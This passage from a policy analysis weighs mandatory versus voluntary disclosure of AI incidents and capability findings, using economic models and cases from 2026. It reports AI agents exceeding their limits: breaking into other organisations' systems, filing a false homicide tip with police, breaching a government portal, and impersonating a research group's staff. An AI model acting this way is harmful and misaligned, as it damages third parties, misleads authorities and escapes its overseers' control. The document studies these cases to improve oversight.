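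Anthropic detected the tip in late September, according to Hoefer. It told the police on 7 October, two days before its public report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police criticised the delay.

| | Hugging Face intrusion | False tip to Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 July |
| Developer's detection | 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | late September |
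| Notice to the affected party | 20 July | 7 October |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 9 October |
| Time from start of event to notice | 9 days | 81 days |

Most of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew that anything had happened, and no promise about whom to tell could have shortened that period. Once it knew, Anthropic took one to two weeks to tell the police, whereas OpenAI took one day to tell Hugging Face. A false tip was much less urgent than a break-in, but detectives could have spent those weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist.

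The case also shows that "the government" is made up of separate bodies with different powers. Anthropic said that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. The White House could set policy for the whole industry, but only the Philadelphia police could remove the tip from their files. A company could keep a promise to inform "government" by briefing one federal office, without telling a city police department that it was acting on false information.

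Private notices gave the agencies concerned most of what they needed from a disclosure. The public report gave other developers a reason to check whether their own test agents were submitting real forms. It also let outsiders verify part of Anthropic's account, because the police confirmed in their own statement when the company had told them. Anthropic left some organisations unnamed at the request of affected parties. This was considerate, but outsiders must take the company's word that it notified those organisations.

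*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links the White House's demand for immediate disclosure to Anthropic's reports. Anthropic's private briefing and public report came too close together to tell which mattered more. A confidential briefing alone might have been enough to make officials act, since their own websites were involved.

Independent experts helped with detection, the step where a promise to tell the government would have helped least. Anthropic's scan of its transcripts in July had missed a separate batch. SecurityWeek reports that the company found the batch in August while gathering material for METR, which was investigating the first three break-ins, and that it showed a fourth. In that break-in, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered another organisation's system in January, and for about seven months Anthropic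 did not know there was a break-in to disclose.

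## How a duty to disclose affects testing and candour

Anthropic could not report the January break-in until it had searched the transcripts that recorded it. A duty to disclose can only cover what a developer knows, so a developer that expects trouble from a bad finding has a reason not to look for one. If enough of them did this, a strict duty would leave developers and the government knowing less than before.

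### What economic theory predicts

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) studied this problem for consumer products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. They assume that each company makes a different product and does not know at first how much harm it will cause. The company can pay to find out, at a cost that varies between companies. Buyers know how much harm such products cause on average, but not how harmful a particular product is or whether its maker has tested it. A company that has tested its product can prove the result, and the state can at least sometimes discover that a company is hiding a result. In the basic version of their model, companies do not have to pay for the harm their products cause.

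If disclosure is voluntary, companies announce good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Buyers are wary of a silent company, but they can't assume it is hiding a bad result, because some silent companies have never tested. A company with a very bad result therefore loses less by staying silent than by disclosing it. A mandatory rule removes the option of hiding a bad result, which makes testing less attractive.

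An invented example illustrates how much a duty to disclose can reduce a company's incentive to test. Suppose a product causes harm of either 2 or 6, with equal probability. Its maker earns 16 if buyers know that the harm is 2, 9 if they expect the average of 4, and 4 if they know that it is 6. Under mandatory disclosure, a company that tests earns 10 on average and one that doesn't earns 9, so the test is worth 1. If disclosure is voluntary and half of all companies have tested, buyers expect a harm of about 4.7 from a company that discloses nothing, which then earns about 7.1. A company that tests can disclose a harm of 2 and earn 16, or withhold a harm of 6 and earn 7.1. It earns about 11.6 on average, so the test is worth about 4.4. Companies whose tests cost between 1 and 4.4 would therefore test only under the voluntary rule.

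Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers everything that companies know, but voluntary disclosure leads more companies to test, and those with good results share them. This also holds if companies are liable only for negligence. If they must compensate every victim, however careful they were, the two rules have the same effect, because buyers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk.

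### How well the theory fits AI developers

Frontier developers also have to pay for tests without being sure of the results, and a bad result may hurt them. Buyers avoid a product that will harm them, but an AI model that can find software flaws may attract customers, and most victims of its misuse are not customers. A developer's losses from disclosure would therefore come mainly from delayed releases, lawsuits and political attention rather than from lost sales.

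AI developers also find it harder to excuse their silence by claiming ignorance. They publish test results for their main models, so officials would hardly believe that Google had never checked what a new Gemini model could do in a cyber attack. A developer could more plausibly claim ignorance about a model that only its staff use, or about a danger that has no standard test.

In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, voluntary disclosure can be better than mandatory disclosure because more good news reaches buyers, who then buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. But a health agency that needs time to prepare wants the bad news, which a company would withhold under a voluntary rule. This considerably weakens the case for leaving threshold notices voluntary.

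However, the analysis assumes that a company cannot use what it learns from a test to make the product safer. AI developers test partly to decide which safeguards to build, so skipping a test could leave a dangerous model poorly protected. This makes the objection more serious for AI than for the products Polinsky and Shavell considered. But the need to choose safeguards also gives developers a reason to test, whatever they must disclose.

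The choice of disclosure rule probably still matters for AI, even under strict liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few legal precedents on who must pay when an AI agent causes damage. And no company could fully compensate the victims of a pandemic.

### An illustrative example

The following figures are also invented. Suppose a test costs 1 and has a 20% chance of showing that a model has crossed a capability threshold. That finding is worth 15 to the developer, because it can add safeguards before a customer causes a disaster. If findings stay private, testing yields 2 on average:

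(20% × 15) − 1 = 2

If the developer must disclose a finding, and doing so costs it 12 in delays and legal trouble, testing yields −0.4:

(20% × (15 − 12)) − 1 = −0.4

The developer now does better by not testing, unless something else changes.

| Rule | Result of testing | Result of not testing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings stay private | 2 | 0 | test |
| Disclosing a finding costs 12 | −0.4 | 0 | don't test |
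| The same, with a penalty of 1 for not testing | −0.4 | −1 | test |
| Disclosing a finding costs only 9, with no penalty | 0.2 | 0 | test |

Any penalty above 0.4 would be enough to make the developer test if inspectors always noticed a missing test. If they noticed only one in three, a penalty of 1 would average 0.33, so the developer would skip the test again. A developer that valued the finding at 20 instead of 15 would test without any penalty, even if disclosure reduced its payoff by 12.

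Developers have failed to look for problems. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other companies had not discovered or disclosed their own incidents before the Hugging Face intrusion. Fear of a disclosure duty is an unlikely reason, at least in the United States, because developers had little to fear from the state laws. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far has clearly met those laws' definition of an incident. OpenAI's disclosure even seems to have encouraged other companies to look.

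### Raising the threshold

A developer that writes its own thresholds can also avoid a report by setting them higher. If a model gains ten points a month on a 100-point test, raising the threshold from 60 to 75 delays the report by six weeks. Requiring stronger proof or defining the dangerous ability more narrowly could have the same effect.

Developers have changed thresholds in ways that affect what they must report or submit to review. Google moved one description of a model that might undermine human control into a lower tier, which its disclosure clause does not cover. Anthropic twice revised its threshold for automated AI research, which helps determine when outside review is compulsory. But neither change is good evidence that the company was trying to avoid disclosure. Google's clause is so loose that the company could have stayed silent without moving anything, and Anthropic said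 its threshold had been hard to apply. The EU and state laws do not require a report when a model crosses the developer's own threshold, so they have not yet given companies a reason to raise thresholds to avoid reporting. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on evidence that it could have disputed.

A future law that did tie reports to company thresholds would create the incentive. Officials could weaken it by asking for test scores as well as the company's conclusion. They could also require a developer that raises a threshold to keep reporting against the old one for a year, which would show whether the change had kept anything from being reported.

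### Reports written with a lawsuit in mind

A candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. As Hoefer points out, this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to report late and write as little as possible.

The clearest evidence that companies hold back what they find comes from outside AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes companies burying the findings of technical investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and cites evidence from cyber insurance. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) says fear of exposing trade secrets can lead to under-reporting, citing the difficulty of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI,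 warns of an impasse over safety data unless companies get their lawyers and engineers working more closely together.

AI developers have sent reports that were late or that officials found inadequate, though their reasons are less clear. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of the country's Medicare system, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

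OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their incidents, but the office found the documents insufficient and demanded more, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate security incident known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), although the company was in contact with the office about it. The AI Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

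These cases fit the theory that companies report defensively but do not prove it. OpenAI may have wanted to check its facts before writing to the Australian government, and a company can withhold details to protect its security as well as its legal position.

Some organisations have been candid without any legal duty. In October 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that did not exist, and impersonated its staff. Trajectory published a detailed account of its failures, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, attributes this candour to the certainty that Epoch would publish its own account. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model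 would not face that pressure, because nobody outside the company would have an account to publish.

### Making sure that developers test

Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would clearly be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate testing, because companies then couldn't escape the duty by staying ignorant. They also explain that it can't, because regulators can only require tests they have thought of. The US rules they cite require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test fire resistance but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

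AI developers could exploit such gaps more easily, since a test's result depends heavily on how hard the testers try. A company could run every test on an official list, give the model too little time or too few tools, and truthfully report that it had found nothing. Officials would need to inspect the tests' design or have outsiders run some of them. An outside tester with its own duty to report would also make it much harder for the developer to avoid a finding.

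Regular reports that do not depend on a finding are easier to enforce. Officials could require each developer to list the tests it ran during the quarter, the results, and any planned tests that it dropped. A company with a bad result could then no longer pass as one that had never tested, unless it lied. If a gap in the list led to awkward questions, they would act as the penalty in the example, and their burden on the developer would need to be only slightly more than 0.4. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would similarly require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

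GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, reports that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government testers, breached companies and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already required reports. California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. The EU was notified, but its rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of what developers learn with the rest of the industry.

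GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious cases would require an independent investigation, and developers would have to plan fixes that officials could follow up on. It also calls for rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. An auditor reviewing a threshold finding could also use the preserved data to check whether the company had run its tests properly.

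A broader duty also makes companies write more reports they may regret, since near misses often reveal the same mistakes as accidents. Reporting in stages can help. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the European Commission asks for relatively little about causes at first and leaves firm conclusions to a final report. Under such a system, OpenAI could have told Australia about the breach before deciding what caused it.

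### Confidentiality and legal protection

Confidentiality and legal protection reduce the harm a report does to the company. In the example, the developer would test even without a penalty if it lost less than 10 from disclosure instead of 12. Confidentiality limits the harm from publicity and lost trade secrets, but unless the law forbids it, an agency can still use a report against the company and a court can still order its release.

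GovAI therefore recommends trying out "safe harbor arrangements" that reward candid, early reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) similarly suggests legal protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses.

Aviation has decades of experience with getting people to report their own mistakes. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot recalls entering restricted airspace by mistake because another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction to stay clear. He reported it to NASA's confidential system. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* credits three features of that system: NASA is independent of the aviation regulator, a qualifying report earns a waiver of penalties, and NASA removes identifying details before it stores the report. SAFE, a proposed reporting scheme for AI agents, sets deadlines for telling victims, officials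 and the public, but has no independent body to hold the data and no legal protection.

A duty to report can be combined with protection for those who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* explains that EU aviation law uses both mandatory and voluntary reports, removes names, and has a policy of not punishing honest mistakes. The comparison with AI is limited because aviation protects mainly individual pilots and engineers, who have little to gain from an unsafe flight, whereas an AI company may profit from releasing a model too early. Removing names also does little to hide who reported when there are only a few frontier developers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, examines nine safety-critical industries to work out when each reporting design is appropriate. One of the main differences it discusses is whether reports go to a regulator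 or to a body without enforcement powers.

The US government has moved towards legal protection for companies that disclose. In October, the White House task force threatened unspecified consequences for companies that reported incidents late. On 12 November it advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months, because older standards might discourage companies from sharing information. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, attributes this to an unnamed official. It is too early to tell whether companies will report more. The advice does not stop private lawsuits or bind the states, and California sued OpenAI the same month.

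The main objection is that legal protection for companies that report can shield negligence. A company could skip obvious precautions, report the resulting accident within the deadline and escape punishment. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, companies take proper care because they would otherwise be liable. Full immunity for any company that reports would weaken that incentive as well as being unfair, and the victims might receive nothing.

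A limited protection can avoid most of this. Lawmakers could stop courts and regulators from using the report itself as evidence, but let them use logs, messages and witnesses to establish negligence. Victims could still sue if the company had preserved its records. Protecting only reports made within, say, ten working days would give companies a reason to report before their lawyers had finished editing the report.

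A notice that a model has reached a threshold needs less legal protection than an incident report. A company that reports a dangerous ability is not admitting carelessness, and usually nobody has yet been harmed. The company's greater legal risk comes later, if it releases the model with poor safeguards and the notice is used to prove that it knew of the danger. Protecting companies from that use would be a mistake, because knowing of the danger should make them careful.

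### Employees who report

Employees may be the only people who can tell officials that a company has hidden a finding or cancelled a test. Most of the laws and policies that CSIS compared protect whistleblowers, though New York's RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments do not. Protection against dismissal is of limited use if employees don't know which office to contact, or if the officials there can't judge a technical complaint. Employees may disagree in good faith about whether a test was necessary, so officials should ask questions about a complaint before imposing a penalty.

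Whistleblower protection works best alongside a duty to test. In the earlier example, suppose the developer can also test and hide the result, and that getting caught would cost it 30. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, hiding costs 3 on average, and testing in secret yields 1.4:

(20% × (15 − 3)) − 1 = 1.4

If secret tests are unlikely to be exposed, the developer does better by testing in secret than by disclosing or not testing, so a penalty for skipping tests would not help. If protecting employees who report concealed results raises the chance of exposure to 50%, testing in secret has a payoff of −1. The developer would then prefer not to test, for a payoff of 0, unless skipping the test also carries a penalty. With a penalty of 1, its best choice is to test and disclose.
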